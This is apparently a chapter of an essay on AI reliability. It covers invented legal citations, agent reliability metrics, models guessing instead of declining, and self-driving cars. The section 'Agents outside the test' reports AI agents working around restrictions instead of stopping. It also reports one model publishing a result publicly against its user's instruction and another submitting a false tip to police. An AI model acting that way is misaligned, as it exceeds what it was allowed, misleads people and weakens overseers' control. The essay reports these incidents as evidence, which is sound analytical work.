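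Lawyers should be better able than patients to catch a model's mistakes, since they can look up any case a chatbot cites. In June 2023, in the now notorious case *Mata v. Avianca*, Manhattan federal judge Kevin Castel punished two lawyers for filing a brief full of court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) recalls hoping that the story would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake, and calls that hope naive.

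Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about material that AI invented, usually citations. It held 116 cases when Willison wrote in May 2025. By the end of that year it held 712, about 90% of them from 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Vaquill, a company that sells legal software, counted 2,184 cases on the database's page as it stood on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. Lee (2026) reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that a separate British list reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases that month.

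The number of known cases can grow even if each new model invents fewer citations, so a threefold rise in less than ten months doesn't mean that models became worse. The database doesn't count all filings prepared with AI, but that number has surely grown. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Judges may also have become better at spotting invented citations. However, the database omits cases where nobody caught the invention or the judge didn't write about it.

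Ignorance explains some of the failures. About 60% of the American cases involved people representing themselves, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). They may never have heard of Mata, and many can't afford a lawyer. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that offenders, whether lawyers or not, had most often used chatbots. But lawyers were responsible for the other 40%, despite the court orders, ethics opinions and training courses listed in Riana Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who led the AI subcommittee at a firm with an AI policy and over 200 trained staff. After learning that quotations in his filing were invented, he deleted the quotation marks but didn't correct the filing's false claims about the cases. The court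 ordered him to pay $2,500.

Lawyers are warned that a model can invent a case, but they may come to believe from experience that it doesn't. Suppose that one citation in 200 is false. A lawyer who carefully checks the first 100 has a 61% chance of finding nothing wrong, and may reasonably start to think checking is a waste of time. If the lawyer then stops checking, and each brief contains 30 citations, about one brief in seven will include a false one. A more accurate model makes this worse in one respect, because the lawyer goes longer without finding an error.

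People who use specialised products still need to check the output. The UNC library cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they retrieve real documents before answering. Software can detect that a cited case doesn't exist, but someone has to read a real case to discover that a brief misdescribes it.

Even correcting errors can spread them. Judge Castel attached one of the invented decisions to his ruling as an example. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, at first imported its full text, with links from its citations to other fake cases. They removed it within days and have since developed warnings for rulings that discuss invented citations.

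Courts are a comparatively forgiving setting for this kind of error because an opponent has every reason to look for it, the evidence is on public record, and a judge can often disregard the false authority before ruling. The problem has been well known since 2023, and anyone with access to a legal database can check a citation. It has persisted because people have to do this tedious check every time, usually for no visible benefit. A hospital that relied on doctors to check every AI answer would depend on the same habit, without an opposing party looking for the errors they missed.

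### Four dimensions of reliability

Besides answering questions, an AI agent uses tools to take actions, such as changing a booking or issuing a refund, and may take many of them before anyone looks at the results. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that the usual measure of an agent, the share of tasks it completes, leaves out much of what matters to people who depend on it. They add four dimensions of reliability, borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

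| Dimension | The question | How they measured it | Trend in newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result each time? | Repeated each task and compared outcomes, actions and costs | Still low, with little improvement |
| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Added tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Most models cope with faults and formats, but rewording still upsets many |
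| Predictability | Can it tell when it is likely to fail? | Compared its stated confidence with its results | Better calibrated, but not always better at spotting its own errors |
| Safety | How much harm do its failures do? | Counted broken rules and weighted them by severity | Markedly fewer violations |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA contains 165 tasks that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the rest contained errors. Each agent attempted every task five times.

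Their score for consistent outcomes is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that succeeds all five times scores 1, and so does one that fails all five times. Four successes out of five give a score of only 0.36. For robustness, the researchers divided the agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its normal accuracy. For predictability, they used the Brier score, which penalises an agent by the square of the gap between its confidence and the result. An agent that is 90% sure and wrong loses 0.81 of a point on that task, but only 0.01 if it is right.

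Accuracy rose a great deal over 24 months of releases, while the overall reliability score, an average of the first three dimensions, rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

Some of the improvements would matter in high-stakes work. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated, which means that when they claimed to be 80% confident, they came closer to succeeding 80% of the time. They also broke fewer rules, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. The researchers kept safety out of the overall score so that good average behaviour couldn't hide a rare disaster. The headline finding therefore omits one of the areas where models improved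 most.

Users can't tell from calibration alone which answers to check. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores can't be used to predict which tasks will fail. Models' ability to separate likely successes from likely failures generally improved on τ-bench. It did not improve noticeably on GAIA, and some of the newest models were worse.

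The scoring also makes progress look smaller than many users would find it. An agent that goes from failing a task every time to succeeding four times in five has become much more useful, but its consistency score on that task falls from 1 to 0.36. Agents also lose points for reaching the right result by a different route, which may matter to an auditor but won't to a traveller. The researchers acknowledge that their choice of measures is subjective, that they used only two benchmarks with one set of supporting software for each, and that they relied on a language model to judge safety. Developers have released stronger models since, so the exact scores are already out of date. The case for measuring reliability separately from accuracy is sounder than any particular estimate of the gap between them.

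### When is 90% good enough?

Rabanser and colleagues remark that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. Suppose a job takes an hour to do by hand and six minutes to check. With the agent's help, a worker can finish 100 jobs in 20 hours instead of 100, spending ten hours checking the agent's work and ten redoing the failures. If the checks are good, no errors get through.

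Without the worker, ten errors get through. If each success saves $50 and each uncaught failure costs $500, the company saves $4,500 on the successes and loses $5,000 on the failures, so it would be better off without the agent. The agent breaks even when its failure rate is roughly the saving from a success divided by the cost of a failure. If a failure costs $1 million, the agent must fail less than once in 20,000 jobs to save money. Where a failure kills someone, few people would accept breaking even as the standard.

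Long tasks are harder still. If an agent has a 90% chance of getting each step right and can't recover from a mistake, it completes 10 steps 35% of the time and 20 steps 12% of the time. To complete 20 steps 90% of the time, it must get each one right about 99.5% of the time.

The agent would be much more useful if its failures were predictable. Suppose it failed on ten jobs in 100, and nine of those were among the 20 it flagged as least sure of. A person could do those 20, and the agent would fail on only one of the other 80. A system that asks for help in unfamiliar cases, as in the theoretical results by Plaut and colleagues, would be valuable in practice for this reason.

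Many current models often guess when they should decline to answer. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gave rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

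These percentages are shares of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, not of all questions. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest gives about six wrong answers. One that answers only 60 correctly but guesses on 4% of the rest gives fewer than two. Someone playing a quiz would prefer the first model, but a pharmacist checking doses might prefer the second. The wide spread among leading models suggests that developers have some control over how readily a model guesses. A model tuned to please people who want an answer may guess too readily for use in a pharmacy.

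### Agents outside the test

OpenAI's tests before deployment did not capture some behaviour that appeared when staff were given access to a model that could work unattended for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that earlier models tended to stop when they met a restriction, while this one often looked for a way round it. Some of its actions seemed acceptable one at a time but together produced a result that nobody would have approved.

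OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that examines the whole course of a task and can stop it. In replays of some earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. The company then restored limited access and saw no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks before its July report.

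Iterative deployment worked here much as its defenders describe, with a small group of users, close monitoring and a willingness to stop. This also supports Millidge's advice to make iteration safer instead of giving up on it. But the containment was incomplete. In one case the model published a result on a public website, although its user had told it to report only to colleagues. OpenAI closed the entry quickly but could not undo the disclosure, because other people had already seen the idea and used it in their own work. This leak did little harm.

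Anthropic reported similar problems in October 2026. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* says that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

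In July, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the police system marked it as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and a report in *The Business Times*, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The developer took weeks to learn of the error even though it had access to its own records and was running the test to observe the model. An ordinary business running thousands of agents would probably take longer to notice such an error, particularly if the harm fell on someone else.

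### The dispute over autonomous weapons

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's involvement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that today's leading AI systems were not reliable enough to power them. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

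The Pentagon replied that it did not want to develop weapons that operate without human involvement. But it insisted on the freedom to use the model for all lawful purposes, and said it would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. It then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

The Pentagon's reply addressed who should decide and left Amodei's technical claim largely unanswered. Evidence from medicine, law and office work makes that claim hard to dispute, since models there still fail unpredictably and people often miss the failures. A long record of helpful conversations would not rebut it, because an enemy will deliberately create conditions that are new to the model, and nobody can undo a strike. The Pentagon does have one reasonable point, which is that a supplier knows little about the conditions in which soldiers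 will use its product. But the Pentagon knows less than Anthropic about how often the model fails under each condition, so neither could reliably estimate the failure rate alone.

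## What do driver assistance and robotaxis show about removing the human?

Cars show what happens when a developer removes the person who made a system's errors tolerable. With *driver assistance*, software steers, brakes and accelerates, but a person must watch the road and take over when the software fails. In *driverless operation*, nobody in the car has that job, so the car must handle its own failures. It usually operates only in a limited area or set of conditions.

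Two American companies have taken opposite routes to driverless taxis. Tesla sold driver assistance to ordinary motorists for about a decade before it operated cars without a driver. Waymo, which shares a parent company with Google, never sold driver assistance to the public and introduced its driverless service one setting at a time.

### Failures that never become crashes

Call an error critical if it would cause a crash unless somebody stepped in. A supervised car then crashes at a rate of

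crash rate = critical error rate × share of those errors that the driver misses

Outsiders can usually see only the crash rate. When the company removes the driver, the second term becomes 1, and the crash rate rises to the critical error rate. The table gives invented figures for three versions of the same software.

| Version | Miles between critical errors | Errors the driver catches | Miles between crashes with a driver | Miles between crashes without one |
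|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 99.9% | 1 million | 1,000 |
| Second | 10,000 | 99% | 1 million | 10,000 |
| Third | 100,000 | 90% | 1 million | 100,000 |

The software becomes a hundred times better from the first version to the third, but its crash record stays the same because drivers catch a smaller share of its errors. The third version would still crash ten times as often without a driver as with one, and nobody could learn this from the crash record, even after a billion miles.

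Developers can study takeovers as well as crashes, but not every takeover prevents a crash. Drivers also take over because they are nervous or want a different lane, so engineers have to estimate what the car would have done if the driver hadn't taken over.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles with trained operators in Arizona and 65,000 driverless miles. It lists 47 collisions and minor contacts, of which 18 actually happened and 29 occurred in simulations of what would have followed if the operator had not intervened. Counting only the real contacts would have missed about 60% of the total. The simulated contacts depend on assumptions about how other drivers would have reacted, but counting them is far more useful than treating them as successes.

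Takeovers by private drivers are harder to interpret than those by Waymo's operators. Waymo could question its operators and train them to a common standard, whereas a Tesla owner may take over for any reason or none. Owners' takeovers are therefore a poor basis for a failure rate, but they can be an excellent source of findings, because millions of owners will meet many more strange situations than a few hundred test cars.

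### Why attention falls

In the table, drivers catch fewer errors as the software improves, and there is good reason to expect this. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people watching for rare failures, which they do badly, and takes away the practice they need to deal with them. An American who drives 12,000 miles a year with the second version would meet about one critical error in that time, but would have to be ready for it throughout several hundred hours of driving.

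In about 2013, Google lent employees cars that could drive themselves on freeways and told them to keep watching. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2017 that cameras had filmed people napping, putting on make-up and using their phones at up to 56 miles per hour. The main lesson the company took from this trial, which was a kind of consumer phase, was to skip such a phase, and it stopped developing features that relied on a person to take over in an emergency.

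Later experiments support this. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to film 20 volunteers who drove cars with automated features for a month. Some had a Volvo that could both steer and keep its distance from the car ahead. The sample was small, but by the end of the month these drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. By then, they were also over 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel with the system on as when they drove without it.

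Making people look at the road doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a car on a test track. It drove almost perfectly for about half an hour, until the vehicle ahead moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a large bag in the lane. The test car did not react. Despite reminders and clear instructions about the system's limits, 21 of the drivers hit the object while looking at it. They saw it and expected the car to deal with it. An eye-monitoring camera would have recorded them as attentive.

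Paying someone to watch is not a reliable remedy either. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone. The car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, which might have been enough time for an attentive driver to brake.

### Who backs up whom

Some automation makes driving safer. IIHS research found that cars with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had about half as many police-reported rear-end crashes as the same models without them. Automatic emergency braking leaves the driving to the person and acts only when a collision looks imminent.

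IIHS has not found a similar benefit from partial automation, which steers and controls speed continuously. Its 2024 studies compared BMW and Nissan cars with and without such systems and found no convincing evidence that the systems prevented crashes. Nissans with the feature did crash less often, but this was also true on slower roads, where drivers were unlikely to be using it. The difference may have come from better headlights or the kind of people who bought those versions. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said partial automation was a convenience like heated seats, not a safety feature.

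Emergency braking and partial automation use much of the same hardware, so the contrast between them probably comes from how they divide the work between driver and machine. Emergency braking backs up a driver who is already paying attention, while partial automation uses the driver as the backup and leaves them with less and less reason to pay attention. The evidence suggests that a human fallback adds less safety to a capable system than a developer would calculate by assuming that the person stays as alert as before, though it doesn't prove that partial automation is harmful.

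### Tesla's supervised miles

Tesla released Autopilot in 2015, mainly for freeways, and in 2020 customers began testing its system for city streets, later called Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Both require a driver who is ready to take over. Tesla's cars have driven billions of miles this way, and the company has long presented the results as evidence of safety. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot in use, compared with a national average of one per 702,000 miles. By those figures, a Tesla on Autopilot travels about nine times as far between crashes as an average car.

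Much of that advantage disappears when both figures cover the same kind of crash. Tesla counts crashes in which an airbag or other active restraint deployed, whereas the national figure covers all police-reported crashes. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car safety regulator, airbags deploy in only about 18% of police-reported crashes. At that rate, the national average would be roughly one airbag crash per 3.9 million miles, and Tesla's advantage would shrink from nine times to about 1.6 times.

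Even that comparison sets freeway driving in fairly new cars against all driving in cars of every age. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so a system that people use mostly on freeways will look safe even if it prevents no crashes. The reweighting that applies to an AI assistant's easy and hard inputs also applies to roads. Noah Goodall's *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* makes this kind of correction using earlier Tesla figures. Teslas on Autopilot had about 43% fewer crashes per mile than Teslas driven with only the standard safety features. Adjusting for road type cut the difference to about 10%. After a further adjustment for drivers' ages, Autopilot had about 11% more crashes per mile. The analysis used summary data, so the last figure is not good evidence that Autopilot causes crashes, but it does show that the apparent benefit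 could come entirely from where people used the system and how old they were.

Regulators' investigations reveal more about how the system fails. In April 2024 NHTSA closed a long inquiry into Autopilot after reviewing 956 crashes. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a role. In more than half of the frontal crashes for which it had enough data, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, long enough for an attentive driver to have braked. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen warnings to inattentive drivers, but NHTSA opened a second inquiry because updated cars were still crashing.

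NHTSA's later investigations concern Tesla's Full Self-Driving. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) opened an investigation covering about 2.88 million cars. According to the electric-vehicle news site Electrek, it concerns 58 incidents, including cars running red lights or crossing into opposing lanes. Another investigation began in October 2024 with four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. By March 2026, it covered nine crashes and NHTSA had moved it to a more advanced stage. CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* reports that Tesla's update for the problem might have prevented only three of the nine.

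These crashes are a problem for the idea that a human driver can serve as backup, because fog and sun glare can hinder the driver as well as the cameras. The driver may be least able to catch the system's errors when they are most frequent. NHTSA (2026) is examining whether the system detects when its cameras are impaired and alerts the driver in time to respond.

Crash reports give outsiders limited information. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified the additional deaths from heavily redacted federal records. A report that a system was engaged doesn't establish that it caused the crash, and the missing details are often the ones needed to determine whether it did.

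### From supervision to the Cybercab

In 2019 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that the company would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla launched its first robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, on a small scale and with an employee in each car to intervene. By early 2026 it had reported more than a dozen crashes there, most of them minor, and had kept its descriptions of them confidential.

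On 3 September 2026 Tesla put the Cybercab into service in Austin. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the car has no permanently attached steering wheel, brake pedal, accelerator or mirrors. The agency opened an inquiry the same day into how Tesla had certified that the car met federal safety standards. Passengers have a stop button, which, according to Xinhua's *Tesla launches driverless Cybercab service in U.S. Austin* (2026), makes the car pull over when it is safe and connects them to Tesla's support staff. The button may help a passenger who feels ill, but it does not let them steer round a cyclist the car has failed to detect.

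Tesla's unsupervised robotaxi service was still small. ABC News' *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service in bet riders lose 'no control' fears* (2026) reported that Tesla had just over 200 cars without safety drivers, in six cities, compared with more than 4,000 for Waymo. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* reported that Tesla's robotaxis had driven a million unsupervised miles, about 200 million fewer than Waymo's. Even if nobody had been hurt in that first million miles, by the rule of three the injury rate could still be up to four times that of human drivers.

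Tesla's billions of supervised miles don't count towards that million. The company began with a few dozen vehicles and employees on board, which suggests that it knows this, since it would have had no reason for such caution if the supervised record had established that the cars were safe alone. Supervised driving did show that the software could handle long stretches of ordinary traffic without help, and it gave Tesla examples of unusual situations that a small test fleet would take decades to encounter. But it could not show how often the cars would crash in situations where a driver would have taken over.

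Supervised driving also produced findings that apply directly to robotaxis. Tesla's cars rely on cameras, whereas Waymo's also use radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. If glare blinds the cameras of a supervised Tesla, engineers should expect trouble in a Cybercab with similar sensors. Alerting the driver sooner may fix the problem in a car with a steering wheel, but that remedy doesn't carry over to a Cybercab, which has nobody to alert. It has to detect that its cameras are blinded and slow down or stop safely by itself.

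Tesla could reasonably reply that any company collecting driverless experience has to start somewhere, and that a supervised phase is safer than none. Supervision does make the cars safer if the drivers are attentive, and Tesla did place trained staff in its first robotaxis. But supervised driving by the public also endangers other road users, who never agreed to take part. Given what Tesla could prove in September 2026, the reply supports a slow start like the one in Austin. It gives much less support to Musk's hope, reported by ABC News, of making hundreds of thousands of customers' cars driverless through a software update.

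### Waymo's narrower path

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020 in the suburbs of Phoenix, where the roads are wide and the weather is usually clear, and later moved into San Francisco and Los Angeles. According to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, Waymo usually runs trials on closed courses, then tests in phases on public roads. Regulators also approve the steps. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* records that in November 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved a wider *operational design domain*, the set of places and conditions in which a company's cars may drive themselves.

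The method has given Waymo a long record of driving with nobody at the wheel, which Tesla lacks. In a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025), Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities, adjusting for where in each city the cars drove. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury, with an uncertainty range from 39% to 99%. They also had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. By the autumn of 2026, the company was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

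Waymo's comparison with human drivers avoids the main faults of Tesla's. The cars had no driver to prevent crashes, and the human benchmark covered similar roads and similar kinds of crash. Waymo employees conducted the comparison, but journalists and rivals can check many of the underlying crashes against the reports that the company must file with NHTSA. There is strong evidence that these cars injured fewer people than human drivers would have on the same streets.

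The study covered too few miles to show how often the cars kill people. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about 0.6 deaths over the same 56.7 million miles. Even 200 million miles would be too few, because showing parity with human drivers would take 275 million miles without a death. The study was a full track record for surface streets, but it did not include the freeways Waymo was about to open to passengers.

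Waymo hasn't removed people altogether. When a car's software has low confidence about something, such as whether a lane is blocked, it can request help from remote staff. The staff don't drive the car or watch it continuously, so they can't step in when it suddenly makes a mistake that the software doesn't detect. Waymo's safety record therefore reflects the cars and the remote staff together, under conditions in which few cars need help at once.

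### What a new context exposes

In March 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company and then Waymo's main rival, ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. The car's software had predicted the movement of the bus's rear section from that of the front section, which it could no longer see. The engineer Missy Cummings used Cruise's trouble with these buses as an example at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025). She argued that nobody should assume a system built for one context will work in another, because each context requires new data about its risks.

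Cruise was based in San Francisco and had tested on the city's streets for years, though Cummings described it as having expanded there without enough training on articulated buses. That history makes her general point stronger and harder to act on, because a developer can spend years in a place and still lack experience of a particular arrangement of objects, so defining a "context" by city alone isn't enough.

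In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her too. The Cruise car stopped, but its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so it tried to pull over to the kerb and dragged the woman, trapped underneath, about 20 feet. Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible because it clears the road, but here it made her injuries worse. A person at the wheel would probably have known that someone was under the car. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because it found that the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

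### When every car asks for help at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped at intersections and blocked traffic. Waymo said afterwards that its cars were designed to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 such intersections that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm what their sensors detected. The power cut produced so many requests that the staff fell behind, and the cars waited for replies.

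Suppose 1,000 cars each need help once every four hours, and each request takes 30 seconds. Two people could almost keep up. If every car instead needs help every three minutes, the company needs about 170 people at once, and the human fallback fails even though the cars are as capable as before. This is a *correlated failure*, in which many copies of a system fail at once from one cause. Records from ordinary days, when requests are spread out, are little help in predicting it.

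The cars' caution limited the harm. A car that can't work out how to proceed on a city street can usually stop without hurting anyone, though a row of stationary cars may delay an ambulance. A hospital that sends uncertain cases to a small team of specialists could face the same overload during an epidemic, but it couldn't safely leave a patient who can't breathe waiting for a specialist.

### School buses and the fix that did not finish the job

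American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, so the agency reasoned that other similar incidents had probably already occurred.

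NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of the cause. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that change, the software sometimes classified a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. Both parts served familiar purposes, and the fault came from their combination, much as in the ChatGPT update of April 2025.

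More than 100 million driverless miles did not protect against this fault, because the software that contained it was new. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September, engineers identified the cause in October, and the company finished updating its cars on 17 November. That was quick for the car industry, where owners may take months to bring in a recalled vehicle. But at two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles between the first known event and the completed fix. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

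The violations continued. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query* on 2,895 Waymo cars to investigate whether a recall had solved the problem. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after 17 November 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which draws on the agency's file. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the Austin school district documented 19 violations in all. In one, a car stopped briefly and then set off while a student was crossing the street.

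Most of the incidents happened after the fix, so correcting the identified fault did not eliminate the dangerous behaviour. The cars did not necessarily become worse. The original fault was in wide use for only about two months before the update, and the later period may include many more school days and miles. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate for either period. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March.

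A later incident had a different cause, a mistake by a remote employee. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and asked its remote staff whether this was a school bus with active signals. An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The software had detected its uncertainty and asked a person before acting, as many safety researchers recommend.

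Five other vehicles passed the same bus during that stop. Human drivers often break this rule, and Waymo's safety board considered how often when it decided on the recall. The comparison is fair but limited, because thousands of Waymos share the same software and the same instructions for remote staff. One Waymo's mistake can therefore show how the others are likely to behave, while one careless motorist's mistake doesn't show how the next motorist will.

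According to NHTSA, a driverless Waymo also struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that its car had braked hard and was travelling at less than 6 miles per hour on contact. Some human drivers might well have hit the child at a higher speed, but others might have slowed down earlier on seeing a crossing guard and double-parked cars at the start of the school day.

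### Freeways

Tesla started on freeways, while Waymo left them until late. The difference makes sense because a setting that is easy for driver assistance can be hard for a driverless car. Freeways have no traffic lights, few pedestrians and little crossing traffic, so software can drive for long periods without help, and the driver deals with rare cases such as roadworks. Without a driver, the software must handle those cases itself, and stopping in a fast lane may be as dangerous as continuing.

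Waymo's expansion to freeways is a strong example of patient, staged learning. Its cars drove on California's freeways for years before it offered the public freeway rides in November 2025. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* reports that the company generated synthetic scenarios, varying the behaviour of its own car and of others, and worked out procedures with the California Highway Patrol.

Within six months, Waymo's cars were driving into closed construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that one car on 11 April 2026, and five more on 19 April, drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, or had given more weight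 to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles, and updated the software to recognise such zones better and slow down in them. It began to resume freeway service on 25 June.

The events came in clusters because the cars make the same mistakes. A row of cones that misleads one Waymo is likely to mislead every Waymo that arrives in the same conditions, whereas after one human driver misreads the cones, the next will probably still read them correctly. An average failure rate per mile therefore understates the danger to a road crew working beside a closure that misleads the cars.

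The second fix was also incomplete. Rivers reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. That day, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), three cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another Waymo appeared to try to get round Highway Patrol officers who were slowing traffic. Effective 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas.

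On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no software fix for it yet, so it kept the cars off freeways. The other concerned police officers and emergency workers directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had completed the software update for it on 6 November. That recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

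Waymo reported no collisions from either the closed-lane events behind the November recall or the school-bus fault. These were *near misses*, errors that could have caused harm but did not. Waymo's crash statistics could therefore remain excellent while its cars repeatedly drove towards people at work. Anyone who judged the company by crashes alone would have seen no reason to act, but the DMV acted before anyone was hurt.

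The filings and reports describe 13 entries into construction zones in the spring and 11 closed-lane events in the autumn. If all 24 passed without a collision, and each had the same independent chance of causing one, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about one in eight for that chance. The true figure may be far lower, because the cars can still detect people and brake. But 24 events without a collision are much weaker evidence than millions of miles without one, and the events were not really independent.

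Waymo's cars have had trouble with more than construction zones and school buses. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts the June recall as the company's sixth, after others that concerned chains, gates, utility poles and towed vehicles. In May 2026 Waymo recalled its cars because they might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). These hazards are all ordinary, but each is rare enough per mile that a car can build up a very good average record before meeting many of them, and each needs its own fix.

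Waymo's approach made these failures easier to contain, though it did not prevent them. The company owns its cars, sees what they do and can withdraw them from one kind of road while keeping them on others. It did this in April and May, before the California order. Tesla can send an update to its customers' cars, but it has to rely on millions of drivers to notice the update's faults.

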